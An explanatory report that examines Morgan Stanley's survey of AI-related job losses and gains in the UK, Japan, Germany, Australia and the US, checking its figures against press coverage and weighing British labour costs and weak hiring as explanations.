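# Morgan Stanley's January 2026 survey of AI and jobs in the UK, Japan, Germany, Australia and the US

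## What did Morgan Stanley survey, and how were the results published?

Companies that had used artificial intelligence (AI) for at least a year told the American investment bank Morgan Stanley that AI had caused a net loss of 4% of their jobs over twelve months. British firms reported the largest net loss, 8%, while American firms reported a net gain of 2%.

Official statistics are a poor guide to whether AI removes more jobs than it creates. Statistical offices can count the people who work in a country's shops or car plants, but they do not record why an employer closed or opened a post. Researchers have to infer the reason or ask the employer, and Morgan Stanley asked employers. Its research department writes for investors, who want to know which companies are profiting from AI, and a company can do that partly by reducing its wage bill.

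### The firms and the industries

AlphaWise, Morgan Stanley's in-house survey and data unit, conducted 935 online interviews with company executives in October 2025. *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026), from the Morgan Stanley Institute for Sustainable Investing, gives the date and lists the countries as the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Australia. The "last 12 months" in the answers therefore run from roughly October 2024 to October 2025.

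The survey covered only companies that had been using AI for at least a year. Most had used it for more than two years, according to Rachel Fletcher in *AI at Work* (2026), an episode of Morgan Stanley's podcast. Fletcher heads the bank's European sustainability research and co-wrote the survey report.

The executives worked in five industries:

- consumer staples distribution and retail, which is mostly supermarkets and other sellers of food and household goods
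- real estate management and development
- transportation
- health care equipment and services
- automobiles and components

These categories come from a standard stock-market classification, and some are broader than their names suggest. Morgan Stanley's stock lists put the insurer UnitedHealth and the pharmacy chain CVS under health care equipment and services, and Uber under transportation. Press accounts that shorten the health category to "health-care equipment" make it sound as if it covers only equipment makers.

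The list includes no banks or software companies, which is slightly odd for a study of AI and work. Research that Morgan Stanley published in the summer of 2025 explains the choice. Its analysts estimated that full adoption of AI, including humanoid robots, would be worth $920 billion a year to the companies in the S&P 500, the index of large American firms. They then compared the possible benefit in each industry with the pre-tax earnings they expected for it in 2026. The benefit came to about 28% of earnings for the index as a whole, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *The AI revolution will cut nearly $1 trillion a year*. It exceeded 100% for staples retail, real estate management and transportation, followed by health care equipment and services, cars and professional services. The survey covered all of these except professional services, and Byrd, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping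 AI's Rate of Change*, described the five as the industry groups where they saw the most potential value from AI.

Businesses with large payrolls and thin profits come out high in this kind of ranking. If a supermarket chain pays $100 million in wages and earns $20 million before tax, saving a fifth of the wage bill with AI would double its earnings. The same saving would add only 4% to the earnings of a chip designer with the same wage bill and earnings of $500 million, which is why semiconductors and computer hardware came near the bottom. So the five industries are the ones where Morgan Stanley thought labour savings would matter most to shareholders, which need not be the ones where AI does the work best.

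Before the survey, Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* (2025) argued that AI could have a net positive effect on job growth, as earlier technologies had, though with a great deal of retraining. Stephen Byrd, who leads the bank's thematic research, later said that the size of the net loss in the survey "surprised us". He also called the results a likely worst case. Fletcher made a similar point on the podcast, explaining that the bank had picked experienced users of AI in industries where it expected large effects. The 4% figure therefore applies only to those firms, not to a whole economy.

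Morgan Stanley has not published the number of interviews or firms in each country. An even split would give 187 interviews per country. The published averages are compatible with an even split, since the simple average of the five national results is a net loss of 4.2%, close to the bank's all-country average of 4%. This is weak evidence, because a weighted average of an uneven sample could also be about 4%.

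### What counted as a job lost or gained

The executives described how AI had affected positions at their companies over the year. Byrd and colleagues report the answers in seven groups, combined across the five countries.

| Answer | Share of positions (%) | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15 | AI made no difference to the position |
| Eliminated | 11 | The firm abolished the job because of AI |
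| Not backfilled | 12 | The holder left and, because of AI, the firm did not replace them |
| New hires | 18 | The firm took someone on because of AI |
| Retrained | 27 | The holder stayed and learned new skills |
| Redeployed | 16 | The holder stayed with the firm and moved to other work |
| Other | 2 | Anything else |

Three of the seven groups enter the headline figure:

**Net job change (%) = 100 × (AI-related hires − jobs eliminated − jobs not backfilled) ÷ total jobs**

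A firm of 100 people that matched the all-country answers would have eliminated 11 jobs, left 12 unfilled and hired 18 people. That is a net loss of 5 jobs, whereas Morgan Stanley published a net loss of 4.

Rounding can explain the difference. If the exact figures were 10.7, 11.7 and 18.2, a chart would show them as 11, 12 and 18, but the loss would be 4.2. The bank's breakdown by company size has the same kind of discrepancy. Among firms with 50 to 249 employees, 10% of jobs eliminated and 8% not backfilled are given as a combined 17%, evidently because the analysts did the calculations before rounding.

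The denominator is less straightforward. The seven answers add up to 101, which is 100 allowing for rounding, so the 18 new hires seem to be included in the 100 positions. If so, the hypothetical firm began the year with only about 82 jobs, and a net loss of 4 is close to 5%. Morgan Stanley does not make this adjustment, and newspapers have repeated its unadjusted percentages.

Byrd and colleagues also combine the "no change", retrained and redeployed groups as "retained staff", which they put at 56%. The figures for the three groups in their chart add up to 58%, slightly too large a gap for rounding alone to explain. The discrepancy does not affect the net job change, which uses none of those groups.

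"Net job loss" can also be misread in two ways. Around half of the lost positions were jobs not backfilled, where nobody was dismissed. These losses affect applicants who never see the vacancy, and a count of redundancies would miss them. The formula also includes only the changes that executives attribute to AI, so a retailer could report a 4% loss on this measure in a year when it opened twenty shops and its total staff grew. Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026), the bank's public article on the survey, describes the result as a 4% net decline in headcount, but the data don't show that total headcount fell. It is also uncertain whether executives can judge which changes AI caused.

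### The combined results

Industries varied widely around the all-country average. Car companies reported a net loss of 10%, the worst of the five industries, while real estate firms reported a net gain of 1%.

Results varied even more by company size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees reported a net gain of 4%, while those with 501 to 1,000 reported a net loss of 15%. Morgan Stanley said publicly that larger corporations had made the more pronounced cuts. That is true compared with the smallest firms, but losses did not keep growing with size. Companies with more than 10,000 employees reported a net loss of 5%, the same as those with 250 to 500. The 15% peak came mainly from jobs not backfilled, which accounted for 21% of positions, nearly twice the all-country figure. Without knowing how many firms of that size took part, it is hard to tell whether the peak is a real pattern or just reflects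 the answers of a few dozen executives.

Companies eliminated or left unfilled more early-career positions than positions at any other experience level. Employees with two to ten years of experience were the most likely to get retraining or a different job in the same company. Morgan Stanley found this pattern across industries and regions.

The interviews also covered productivity, and the average firm reported a net gain of 11.5% from AI over the year. Nearly half of the firms reported a gain of 1% to 10%, about a third reported 11% to 20%, and 14% of firms reported more than 20%. These figures are also executives' own estimates. They were arguably the main news for the bank's clients, since a firm that gets more output from fewer staff should earn more.

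### From client report to headlines

Morgan Stanley sent the survey report, *AI Adoption and the Future of Work: Survey Results Highlight Surprising Depth of Impact*, to clients on 15 January 2026. It did not release the full text to the public. Outsiders know about the survey from a news story and from later Morgan Stanley material that reused some of the results.

Morgan Stanley shared its client study of five industries in five countries with Bloomberg, and Insurance Journal reprinted Bloomberg's article on 26 January. The article led with Britain, where the 8% net job loss was twice the international average, and mentioned it alongside rising payroll costs and a cooling British labour market. The study therefore reached the public mainly as a story about the UK.

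Morgan Stanley published its own article on 5 February, with a different emphasis from the earlier headlines. It opens with productivity and closes with advice for investors. It lists the countries surveyed as the US, Germany, Japan and Australia, leaving out the UK, which had made the headlines ten days earlier. The bank gave no explanation, but the omission looks like a mistake, because the Institute for Sustainable Investing counts all five countries in the same 935 interviews. The article's net loss figure of 4% also suggests that the UK was included, since the simple average for the other four countries is a net loss of 3.25%, which would round to 3%.

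Byrd and colleagues' stock-mapping report followed six days later. It is a long document on some 3,600 companies and reproduces several of the survey's charts, including one with the national figures. It is easy to misquote because it also contains a separate poll, in which Morgan Stanley's own analysts predicted how AI would change staffing at the companies they follow over the next one to two years. In the AlphaWise survey, executives described what had happened at their own companies over the previous year.

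Fletcher discussed the survey on the podcast on 20 February. She named the UK among the five countries, repeated the figure of an 8% net job loss there, and warned that separating the effects of AI from wider economic forces "remains challenging".

The bank then ran a second wave of the survey in the industries it had left out of the first, which was conducted in October 2025. In April 2026, AlphaWise interviewed 808 senior executives from banks, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services in the same five countries. The bank chose these industries partly because investors had been asking about AI and employment in them. Clients received the results on 11 May. Pound Sterling Live's article *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock as UK Job Losses Mount* gives a net job loss of 5% across all five countries, with 12% of jobs eliminated, 15% not backfilled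 and 22% new hires.

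## How large was the reported change in each country?

British firms reported the largest net job loss, one percentage point more than Japanese firms. Byrd and colleagues split each country's result into jobs lost and AI-related hires.

| Country | Jobs lost: eliminated or not backfilled (%) | AI-related hires (%) | Net job change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 23 | 15 | −8 |
| Japan | 24 | 17 | −7 |
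| Germany | 24 | 20 | −4 |
| Australia | 24 | 20 | −4 |
| United States | 17 | 19 | +2 |

Morgan Stanley's chart shows net job losses as positive numbers, so the US gain appears as −2.

If a British firm with 1,000 positions had matched the UK survey results, it would have lost 230 positions and hired 150 people, for a net loss of 80 jobs. An American firm of the same size that matched the US results would have lost 170 positions and hired 190 people, for a net gain of 20 jobs.

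Like the all-country figure, these percentages are probably a little too small, because the total seems to include the new hires. If so, only 85 of every 100 British positions existed at the start, and a net loss of 8 is 9.4% of those starting jobs. The same adjustment gives a loss of 8.4% for Japan, a loss of 5% for Germany and Australia, and a gain of 2.5% for the US. The countries stay in the same order, so the published figures are still adequate for comparing them.

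Rounding makes the gap between Britain and Japan, in first and second place, uncertain. Morgan Stanley publishes whole numbers, so Britain's 8% could be anything from 7.5% to 8.5%, and Japan's 7% anything from 6.5% to 7.5%. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. Bloomberg's story, as reprinted by Insurance Journal, leaves out the Japanese figure, so its readers can't tell that another country came close to Britain.

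The net figures also do not show the total amount of hiring and cutting. Jobs lost and AI-related hires together came to 44% of positions in Germany and Australia, 41% in Japan, 38% in Britain and 36% in the US. Although this total was higher in Germany than in Britain, German firms had half the net loss of British firms because they made five hires for every six jobs lost, while British firms made about two for every three. Japanese firms made roughly seven hires for every ten jobs lost, and American firms made slightly more than one for each job lost.

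### Was Australia's loss 2% or 4%?

Accounts of the survey differ on Australia. A one-sentence summary of the Bloomberg story, posted on the news site Ben's Bites under the name of Bloomberg's Irina Anghel, gives a net job loss of 2%. *Business leaders are using AI as a "license to reduce headcount"*, from the technology news site ITPro, lists jobs lost and new hires separately. Its figures for Australian firms are 24% and 20%, the same as for German firms, which implies a net loss of 4%. The two accounts agree on the other four countries.

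The all-country average looks like a way to choose between them, but it doesn't work. If the five countries count equally, the two versions give:

- **Australia at −4:** (−8 − 7 − 4 − 4 + 2) ÷ 5 = −4.2
- **Australia at −2:** (−8 − 7 − 4 − 2 + 2) ÷ 5 = −3.8

Both averages round to −4, the figure Morgan Stanley published. A two-point change in one country moves the five-country average by only 0.4, so the rounded figure can't be used to detect the error.

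The correct figure for Australia is a net loss of 4%. It comes from a chart by Byrd and colleagues, who work for Morgan Stanley, the bank that ran the survey. The chart shows 24% lost and 20% hired. The report's chapter on Asia, written by a different group of analysts, also gives net losses of 4% for Australia and 7% for Japan. ITPro's separate figures match the chart for all five countries.

It is unclear where the 2% figure for Australia came from. The Bloomberg text in Insurance Journal doesn't give one. The only 2 among the net results in the bank's chart is for the US, so someone may have copied the wrong number, but that is a guess. The corrected figure of 4% matches Germany's and the all-country average, whereas 2% would have put Australia halfway between Germany and no change.

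### Did Britain differ only in hiring?

Press accounts attributed Britain's result to weaker hiring, saying that British firms lost about as many jobs to AI as firms elsewhere but hired fewer people. Bloomberg reported that AI had led British employers to cut or not backfill around a quarter of their roles, "similar to peers in other countries", and that they were significantly less likely to increase hiring. *UK Leads Major Economies in AI-Related Job Losses, Morgan Stanley Says* (2026), an article on the technology site eWeek, likewise described the British cuts as broadly in line with other countries and said Britain lagged in creating new roles. *UK job cuts signals AI productivity outpacing workforce transitions*, published by the CHRO Association, an American association of human resources chiefs, said that job displacement was similar across all five countries and only job creation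 varied.

The country table makes it possible to check this. The gap between Britain and any other country has two parts:

**Gap = (British jobs lost − the other country's jobs lost) + (the other country's hires − British hires)**

| Britain compared with | Gap in net job change (points) | From more jobs lost | From fewer hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Germany | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Australia | 4 | −1 | 5 |
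| United States | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The press explanation holds when Britain is compared with Japan, Germany and Australia. British firms lost slightly fewer jobs than firms in those countries (the −1), and their lower hiring more than accounts for the gap in net job change. The one-point difference could be mostly rounding, so it is safest to treat the four countries as level on jobs lost.

British firms lost 23% of positions, the same as the all-country average, but hired 15% compared with the average of 18%. This difference in hiring explains three points of the published four-point gap in net job change, and rounding can explain the fourth.

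The comparison with the US is different because job losses account for six of the ten percentage points between the two countries. British firms lost 23% of positions and American firms lost 17%. Lower British hiring accounts for the other four points. The figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the true split could be closer to half and half, but job losses would still explain a large part of the gap. If British firms had hired at the American rate, with everything else unchanged, they would still have reported a net loss of 4%. If they had kept their low hiring rate but lost jobs at the American rate, the net loss would have been 2%.

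Bloomberg's "similar to peers" is true of three of the four peers but not of the US, the country that the press most often compared with Britain. eWeek reported that American firms used their productivity gains to expand hiring and British companies did not, but British companies did make AI-related hires equal to 15% of positions. The CHRO Association's general rule is wrong when the US is included, since jobs lost ranged over seven percentage points across the five countries (17% to 24%) and hires over only five (15% to 20%).

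American firms stood out for how few jobs they lost. They lost 17% of positions and hired 19%, while firms in the other four countries lost 23.75% and hired 18% on average. Fewer losses therefore account for 6.75 points of the 7.75-point gap in net change, and more hiring for one. This casts some doubt on a common explanation, given by Fletcher, that AI-related hiring caused the US net gain. Relative to their size, American firms made fewer AI-related hires than German or Australian firms, and only one point more than the all-country figure. Their hiring did exceed their losses, but German firms hired at a higher rate and still reported a net loss.

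Fletcher was more careful about Britain than the press accounts were. She attributed the British loss primarily to lower hiring, and also to a high level of positions not backfilled. Morgan Stanley has not published the British split between jobs eliminated and jobs not backfilled, so it can only be inferred roughly from her remark. Across all five countries, 11% of jobs were eliminated and 12% were not backfilled, for a total loss of 23%. Britain's total was also 23%, so if more than 12% of British jobs were not backfilled, British firms eliminated about 11% or less.

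That would mean British firms eliminated jobs no more often than firms in the survey as a whole, and possibly less often. The British result would then come mostly from firms not replacing people who left and creating few new jobs. This would affect applicants more than existing staff, in Japan as well as in Britain, since Japanese firms also hired less than average.

### Did bigger productivity gains go with bigger job losses?

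The executives also estimated how much AI had raised their firms' productivity over the same twelve months. Byrd and colleagues reported the largest average gain in Australia, at 14%, followed by Japan at 12%. Fletcher gave 10.8% for the US and 10% to 11% for the European (British and German) firms. Morgan Stanley said Germany had the smallest gain of the five, but its public article did not give the German figure. The average was 11.5%.

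Bloomberg instead reported an average productivity gain of 11.5% at British companies, and eWeek and ITPro repeated this figure. It is above Fletcher's range for Europe and identical to the all-country average, which suggests that someone confused the British average with the all-country one. The trade magazine HRD's *AI job cuts hit UK hardest* gave 11.5% as the average for all the companies in the study.

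The five-country average also supports this. If the countries are weighted equally, an average gain of 11.5% means that the five gains add up to 57.5. Australia, Japan and the US account for 36.8 of that, which leaves 20.7 for Britain and Germany, or about 10.4% each on average. That is well inside Fletcher's range. A British gain of 11.5% would leave Germany with about 9.2%, which is outside it. This is not proof, because the Australian and Japanese figures are rounded and the countries may not be weighted equally.

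The same sentence of Bloomberg's story adds that almost half of the British firms reported even greater gains. Across all five countries, about 47% of firms reported gains above 10%. British firms could have had the same distribution as everyone else, but it is more likely that both numbers in Bloomberg's sentence describe the whole survey. Fletcher co-wrote the report and was speaking after the Bloomberg story appeared, so her figure of 10% to 11% is the better guide to Britain.

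Bloomberg's main comparison holds whether the British productivity gain was 10.5% or 11.5%. Either figure is close to the American 10.8%, while the two countries' job results were ten percentage points apart. Australian firms reported a 14% productivity gain and German firms about 10%, so the CHRO Association's summary of about 11% to 12% in all five countries understates the variation.

The results give no sign that firms cut more jobs where AI raised productivity more, though five countries are too few to rule out a relationship. Australia reported the largest productivity gain and Germany the smallest, but their figures for jobs lost, hires and net change were identical. The productivity ranking also changed between waves. In the second wave, which covered different industries, British firms reported the largest gain of any country, at 10.3% against an average of 9.6%, according to Pound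 Sterling Live.

Similar productivity gains can lead to different job changes because a firm can either produce the same amount with fewer people or keep its staff and produce more. If "productivity" here means output per employee, and the whole workforce shrank or grew by the reported net job change, a British firm with 10.5% more output per employee and 8% fewer employees would produce about 2% more (1.105 × 0.92 = 1.017). An American firm with a 10.8% gain and 2% more employees would produce about 13% more (1.108 × 1.02 = 1.130). On these assumptions, British firms used most of the gain to employ fewer people, while American firms used it to grow.

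The American figure is hard to believe. An extra 13% of output in a single year, all of it due to AI, would be extraordinary for supermarkets, hauliers and car makers. Executives may have been thinking only of the tasks where they use AI, or giving a generous round number. Morgan Stanley has not published the wording of the question. The productivity figures are probably good enough to show that British and American firms felt similar benefits, but not to calculate how much extra each country produced.

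### Which career stages lost the most positions?

Early-career employees lost the most positions, but published accounts define the group differently. Morgan Stanley's article defines early-career employees as those with no previous experience, while Bloomberg reported that the early-career posts employers in Britain cut most often were those requiring two to five years' experience.

Under the first definition, the worst affected are school leavers and graduates looking for a first job. Under the second, they are people who already have a job and might expect a promotion soon. Everyone in Bloomberg's group also falls within the two-to-ten-year range, where Morgan Stanley found the most retraining and redeployment, so the two accounts disagree about whether these people are the most exposed or the most adaptable.

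The two accounts could both be right. Bloomberg's statement is about Britain and Morgan Stanley's is about the whole survey, so British firms may have cut at a slightly later career stage than firms elsewhere. A group can also have high rates of both job loss and retraining if most of its members experience one or the other. Something like this seems to have happened in the second wave. Pound Sterling Live reported that employees with less than ten years' experience were the most at risk of losing their jobs, while firms expected candidates with two to ten years' to be the most attractive hires over the following year.

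Different writers may also have used "early-career" for different groups, since the survey may have had separate categories for people with no experience and people with two to five years. Morgan Stanley's article uses "entry-level" and "early-career" interchangeably, which makes the categories harder to tell apart.

HRD applied the two-to-five-year finding to all the countries surveyed, while Bloomberg applied it only to the UK. HRD's version looks like a misreading, because much of its article follows Bloomberg's and the wider claim conflicts with Morgan Stanley's own definition.

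The evidence for individual countries is limited. Byrd and colleagues report that AI affected early-career roles disproportionately in Australia and Japan, and that mid-level employees there had the greatest capacity for retraining and redeployment. They give no percentages for these findings, and Morgan Stanley has published none for Britain, Germany or the US, so it is not possible to tell whether Britain's low hiring affected beginners more than hiring elsewhere did.

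## Did labour costs and a weak economy make Britain's loss larger?

The usual explanation for Britain's 8% net job loss is that firms adopted AI when labour costs were rising and the economy was weak. Fletcher said only that other factors "could" be amplifying AI's impact in the UK, such as higher unemployment among younger workers and a labour market weakened by higher labour costs.

Bloomberg's story, as reprinted by Insurance Journal, mentioned payroll costs, slow growth and political instability alongside the survey results, but did not say that they had caused Britain's 8% loss. HRreview's *AI leaves UK ‘with fewer jobs than it creates’ as hiring slows* did report a link, saying that Morgan Stanley's report had attributed Britain's weak job creation to such pressures.

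Bloomberg also quoted Justin Moy, who runs EHF Mortgages in Chelmsford. He said rising staff costs were driving more small businesses to use AI and outsourcing for work that local people used to do. Moy's industry was not in the survey, and he was talking about outsourcing as well as AI, but he describes how higher labour costs could lead to more AI-related job losses.

### How much did the cost of employing someone rise?

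In October 2024 the British government announced that employer national insurance, a payroll tax, would rise from April 2025. Under the changes set out in the policy paper *Changes to the Class 1 National Insurance Contributions Secondary Threshold* (2024), the rate went up from 13.8% to 15%, and employers began paying it on earnings above £5,000 a year instead of £9,100.

For an employee on £25,000, the yearly tax changed as follows:

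- **Before:** (£25,000 − £9,100) × 13.8% = £2,194
- **After:** (£25,000 − £5,000) × 15% = £3,000

The employer pays £806 more, which adds 3% to the combined cost of wages and tax. Most of the increase (£566) comes from the lower threshold. That part is the same for everyone who earns more than £9,100, so the rise is proportionally largest for low-paid and part-time staff.

| Annual pay | Tax before | Tax after | Increase | Increase as share of wages plus tax (%) |
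|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £124 | £750 | £626 | 6.2 |
| £25,000 | £2,194 | £3,000 | £806 | 3.0 |
| £50,000 | £5,644 | £6,750 | £1,106 | 2.0 |

A supermarket with many part-time staff therefore faced a larger percentage increase than a software company.

Many small firms did not pay more, because the government also raised the Employment Allowance, the amount an employer can deduct from its total bill, from £5,000 to £10,500. A firm with six employees on £25,000 each would have paid £665 less than before. The policy paper estimated that about 940,000 employers would pay more, 250,000 would pay less and 820,000 would see no change. This weakens Moy's point for the smallest businesses, although a seventh employee would still cost that firm £806 more than under the old rules.

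The minimum wage also rose in April 2025, to £12.21 an hour for people aged 21 and over and £10.00 for those aged 18 to 20, according to Business Wales' *National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage rates 2026*. The Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025) puts the increase in the adult rate at 6.7%. Both rates rose again in April 2026, to £12.71 and £10.85. The Low Pay Commission's *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* gives these increases as 4.1% and 8.5%. They came after the October 2025 interviews.

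Together, the 2025 changes raised the annual cost of employing an adult for 37.5 hours a week on the minimum wage by about £2,500, from roughly £24,100 to £26,600. This was an increase of 10%, or about 7% after inflation. The Independent's *Younger and lower-paid workers hit hardest by rising labour costs, figures show* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a think tank, also estimated a real increase of around 7% for an entry-level hire. The institute's estimate included changes to employment rights.

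### How could higher costs increase the reported loss?

Higher labour costs can make it worthwhile to replace staff with software. Suppose an AI system costing £27,500 a year could do the work of an employee on £25,000. Before April 2025 the employee cost £27,194 including employer tax, slightly less than the software. After the tax rose that month, they cost £28,000, which was more. Both AI and the tax rise caused the job loss, because the firm would have kept the employee if either had been absent.

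Higher labour costs also discourage hiring at firms that don't use AI. A shop that can no longer afford a fifth assistant manages with four. The lost job should not appear in Morgan Stanley's figures unless an executive wrongly attributed its loss to AI.

AI and employment costs might both affect the same hiring decision. A firm might have reason to recruit ten people because of AI, but recruit only seven because of higher employment costs. It would then report fewer AI-related hires and a larger net loss, even though AI had eliminated no additional jobs.

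A weak economy could also increase the loss, because a firm whose staff become more productive needs fewer of them if it cannot sell the extra output. AI and weak demand would then both be causes of the job losses, which is probably closest to what Fletcher meant by amplification.

### How weak was the British labour market?

Unemployment was 5.1% in September to November 2025, the three months around the AlphaWise interviews. Among people aged 18 to 24 it was 13.7%, or 561,000 people, according to Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures in FE News' *ONS Labour Market Data* (2026). The youth rate had been 10.2% three years earlier, according to GPA's *[UK] Bank of England links minimum wage increase to youth unemployment* (2026). The next month's figures were slightly worse, at 5.2% overall and 14.0% for the young, according to FE News' *ONS Labour Market February 2026* (2026).

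The overall unemployment rate has since fallen to 4.6% in July to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026), though the ONS warned that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain. The youth rate also fell that quarter, but Boursorama's *Royaume-Uni* (2026) described it as still high.

Youth unemployment is a poor explanation for weak hiring because it is largely a result of weak hiring. If anything, a large supply of applicants should make recruitment easier and hold down wages. Fletcher's second example is better treated as a sign that British employers were hiring little than as a separate reason for Britain's result.

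### Does the explanation fit the survey results?

Higher labour costs fit Britain's low hiring better than they fit the replacement of staff. If they had mainly pushed British firms to replace people with software, those firms should have lost more jobs to AI than firms elsewhere. They lost more than American firms, but not more than firms in Japan, Germany or Australia. British firms also made the fewest AI-related hires, which is what we would expect if employment costs were discouraging recruitment.

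In 2007 Sweden cut employers' payroll tax from 31% to 15% for people under 26. According to Tax Policy Associates' *Future Jobs roadmap* (2026), the largest study of the cut found that it raised youth employment by two to three percentage points, mostly because employers kept existing staff. If a British tax rise had the reverse effect, it would reduce employment more through departures than through lower hiring.

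The Swedish change was also four times as large as the British increase for someone on £25,000, reducing the cost of a young employee by about 12%. If the effect is proportional, the British change would lower youth employment by only half to three-quarters of a percentage point.

Estimates for Britain vary a lot. Oxford Economics' *What the rise in NICs means for the UK labour market* (2025) modelled a loss of 55,000 jobs, about 0.2% of employees, from the rise in National Insurance contributions. The consultancy warned that the effects could be disproportionate because the minimum wage was rising at the same time.

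The Decision Maker Panel, the Bank of England's monthly survey of finance chiefs at British businesses, which received 2,142 responses in November 2025, points to a larger effect. Between August and October 2025, 44% of firms said they had responded to the tax rise by employing fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 29% said they had cut employment because of the minimum wage. Employment at the firms that blamed the tax fell by 4.5% over the year to November, while employment at the other firms grew by 2.1%. The Bank of England called the tax "an important explanation" for the slowdown in employment growth.

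The tax cannot have caused all of that 6.6-point gap, because the two groups were already 2.9 points apart in November 2024, just after the announcement. The gap widened by 3.7 points over the following year. If the tax caused all of that widening, and the 44% of firms accounted for 44% of jobs, the tax reduced total employment by about 1.6%. This estimate is crude and probably too high, since a firm that was shrinking for other reasons might still blame the tax.

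Even so, 1.6 points is less than half of Britain's four-point gap with Germany and Australia, and about a sixth of its ten-point gap with the US. The full 1.6 points would count towards those gaps only if executives had reported all the jobs lost to the tax as AI losses, or if the tax had stopped them making AI-related hires. Retailers with many low-paid staff may have been affected more than the average firm.

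Labour costs could explain why Britain's loss was the largest, since taking 1.6 points off it would leave 6.4%, below Japan's 7%. But they are unlikely to explain most of the loss.

The Bank of England and Morgan Stanley may also have counted some of the same jobs. At almost the same time, the Bank asked executives how they had responded to a tax, and Morgan Stanley asked how AI had affected jobs. An executive who left a post empty because the work had become both more expensive and easier to automate could truthfully have reported it in either survey.

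### Did employers in the other countries face similar pressures?

British unemployment was above the average for the G7 group of large rich economies, which includes the US, Japan and Germany, according to *Take a chance on me*, a report by Cominetti, Diniz and colleagues (2026) for the Resolution Foundation think tank. In the US, unemployment had also risen gradually and work had become harder to find, according to *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* by Atkinson and Yamco (2026). Yet American firms in the Morgan Stanley survey reported a net gain in jobs.

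Japan's results cast doubt on this explanation, particularly the part about a weak economy. Japanese firms reported a net loss of 7% even though Japan's unemployment rate was around 2.5% during the survey year, about half the British rate. A country evidently does not need high unemployment to report a large AI-related loss. Japan's labour costs were rising, however, with the average minimum wage up about 5% in October 2024, so its results are weaker evidence against the part about costs.

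Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied early-career hiring using records of hires and job adverts in Canada and three of the survey's five countries, the UK, the US and Australia. By 2025 the share of new hires going to early-career workers was 8% to 11% below its 2019 level in all four countries, according to the University of Warwick's announcement of the study (2026). A British tax cannot explain a fall that was about as large in the US and Australia. Lambert and Schindler found that the shift to remote work predicted the decline better than exposure to AI did. But they measured only the share of hires going to early-career workers, so total hiring could still have fallen further in Britain than in the other countries.

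### Can researchers separate the tax rise from AI?

One approach is to compare British firms with each other, since they all faced the same tax rules but some do much more work that AI can perform. *Generative AI* (Egan, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, summarises such a study by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London. The study found that firms highly exposed to AI reduced employment by 4.5%, almost entirely in junior roles, and became 16 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies.

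The tax rise probably did not cause that difference. It raised the cost of low-paid jobs by a larger percentage, whereas the jobs most exposed to AI are mainly office jobs, many of which pay more than shop or hospitality work. On its own, the tax rise should have done more damage at the less exposed firms.

Egan concluded that AI was probably amplifying a slowdown in youth employment that also had other causes. A later post on the same blog, *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), found that job adverts had fallen most in AI-exposed occupations, but called it "premature" to attribute this to AI with confidence. The British labour market had gone through several shocks close together, including a correction after firms overhired following the pandemic.

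These comparisons are less helpful for the industries Morgan Stanley surveyed, which include supermarkets. McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive* attributes the fall in vacancies for lower-skilled work, such as sales assistant jobs, to weak consumer demand and rising employment costs rather than AI. If that is right, British retailers had good reasons to hire fewer people regardless of AI, and some may have attributed the reduction to AI anyway.

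Timing is the strongest evidence against the tax as the main cause of weak youth hiring. *Why has the NEET rate risen?* (2026), an Institute for Fiscal Studies study of young people not in education, employment or training, used payroll records to follow employment at each age. Employment among 21- to 24-year-olds began to fall at the end of 2022, two years before the government announced the tax rise. The pace of the decline did not obviously change at the announcement or when the rise took effect. Employers also pay no national insurance for most employees under 21.

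The IFS could not tell whether minimum-wage increases had a sizeable effect on youth employment. Cominetti and colleagues estimated a small effect. If youth rates had stayed at their 2023 level relative to the adult rate, employers would have hired another 15,000 people aged 16 to 20 in 2025–26. Restoring the old national insurance threshold for under-25s would bring only 7,000 more young people into work.

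The IFS results don't clearly favour AI as the cause either. The share neither working nor studying rose by a similar amount among recent graduates and non-graduates entering the labour market, although many people expected AI to affect graduate jobs most. AI could still have affected both groups equally, or reduced graduate jobs while minimum wages reduced other jobs. The IFS evidence on timing also covers only young people. The Decision Maker Panel covers employees of all ages, and its data show that the gap between firms did widen after the tax announcement.

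## Did Britain's employers, investors or mix of jobs make the difference?

Labour costs probably explain less than half of the gap between Britain and Germany. Any explanation for the rest has to account for British firms making fewer AI-related hires than German firms (15% of positions against 20%) while losing about as many jobs, and it has to be compatible with Japan's 7% net job loss.

### Did British boards cut too early?

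Rebecca Hinds heads the Work AI Institute at Glean, a company that sells AI software to businesses. She told ITPro that British boards seem particularly prone to "cutting first and measuring later". In her view, executives treat an investment in AI tools as permission to cut staff, often before the tools have made anyone more productive. She suggested that the reasons might be shareholder pressure, demands for savings and a political climate focused on headcount.

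Glean has a commercial interest in this argument. If job cuts go badly because managers were hasty, the software isn't to blame, and the remedy is to use it better. Hinds could still be right, but she didn't compare British boards with boards elsewhere. ITPro mentioned earlier research in which British business leaders regretted replacing staff with AI, but that finding isn't a comparison either.

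British boards don't seem to have been unusually quick to cut jobs. British firms lost more jobs than American firms, but slightly fewer than firms in Japan, Germany and Australia. British firms also had time to measure the results of using AI, since most firms in the survey had used it for more than two years.

British firms reported productivity gains of 10% to 11%, but this is weaker evidence against Hinds than it seems. If a firm cuts its staff by 8% and still produces the same amount, its output per employee rises by 8.7% (1 ÷ 0.92 = 1.087), whether or not AI helped. An executive could cut jobs first, see output per employee rise, and credit AI.

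Other British evidence gives Hinds some support. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) analysed a survey of 672 British businesses, most of them small or medium-sized. Firms already using AI were more optimistic about future productivity gains than firms that only planned to use it. But the paper also cites research in which most firms reported no measurable gain so far. Managers may therefore be more confident in AI than their measurements justify, though that could be true in any country.

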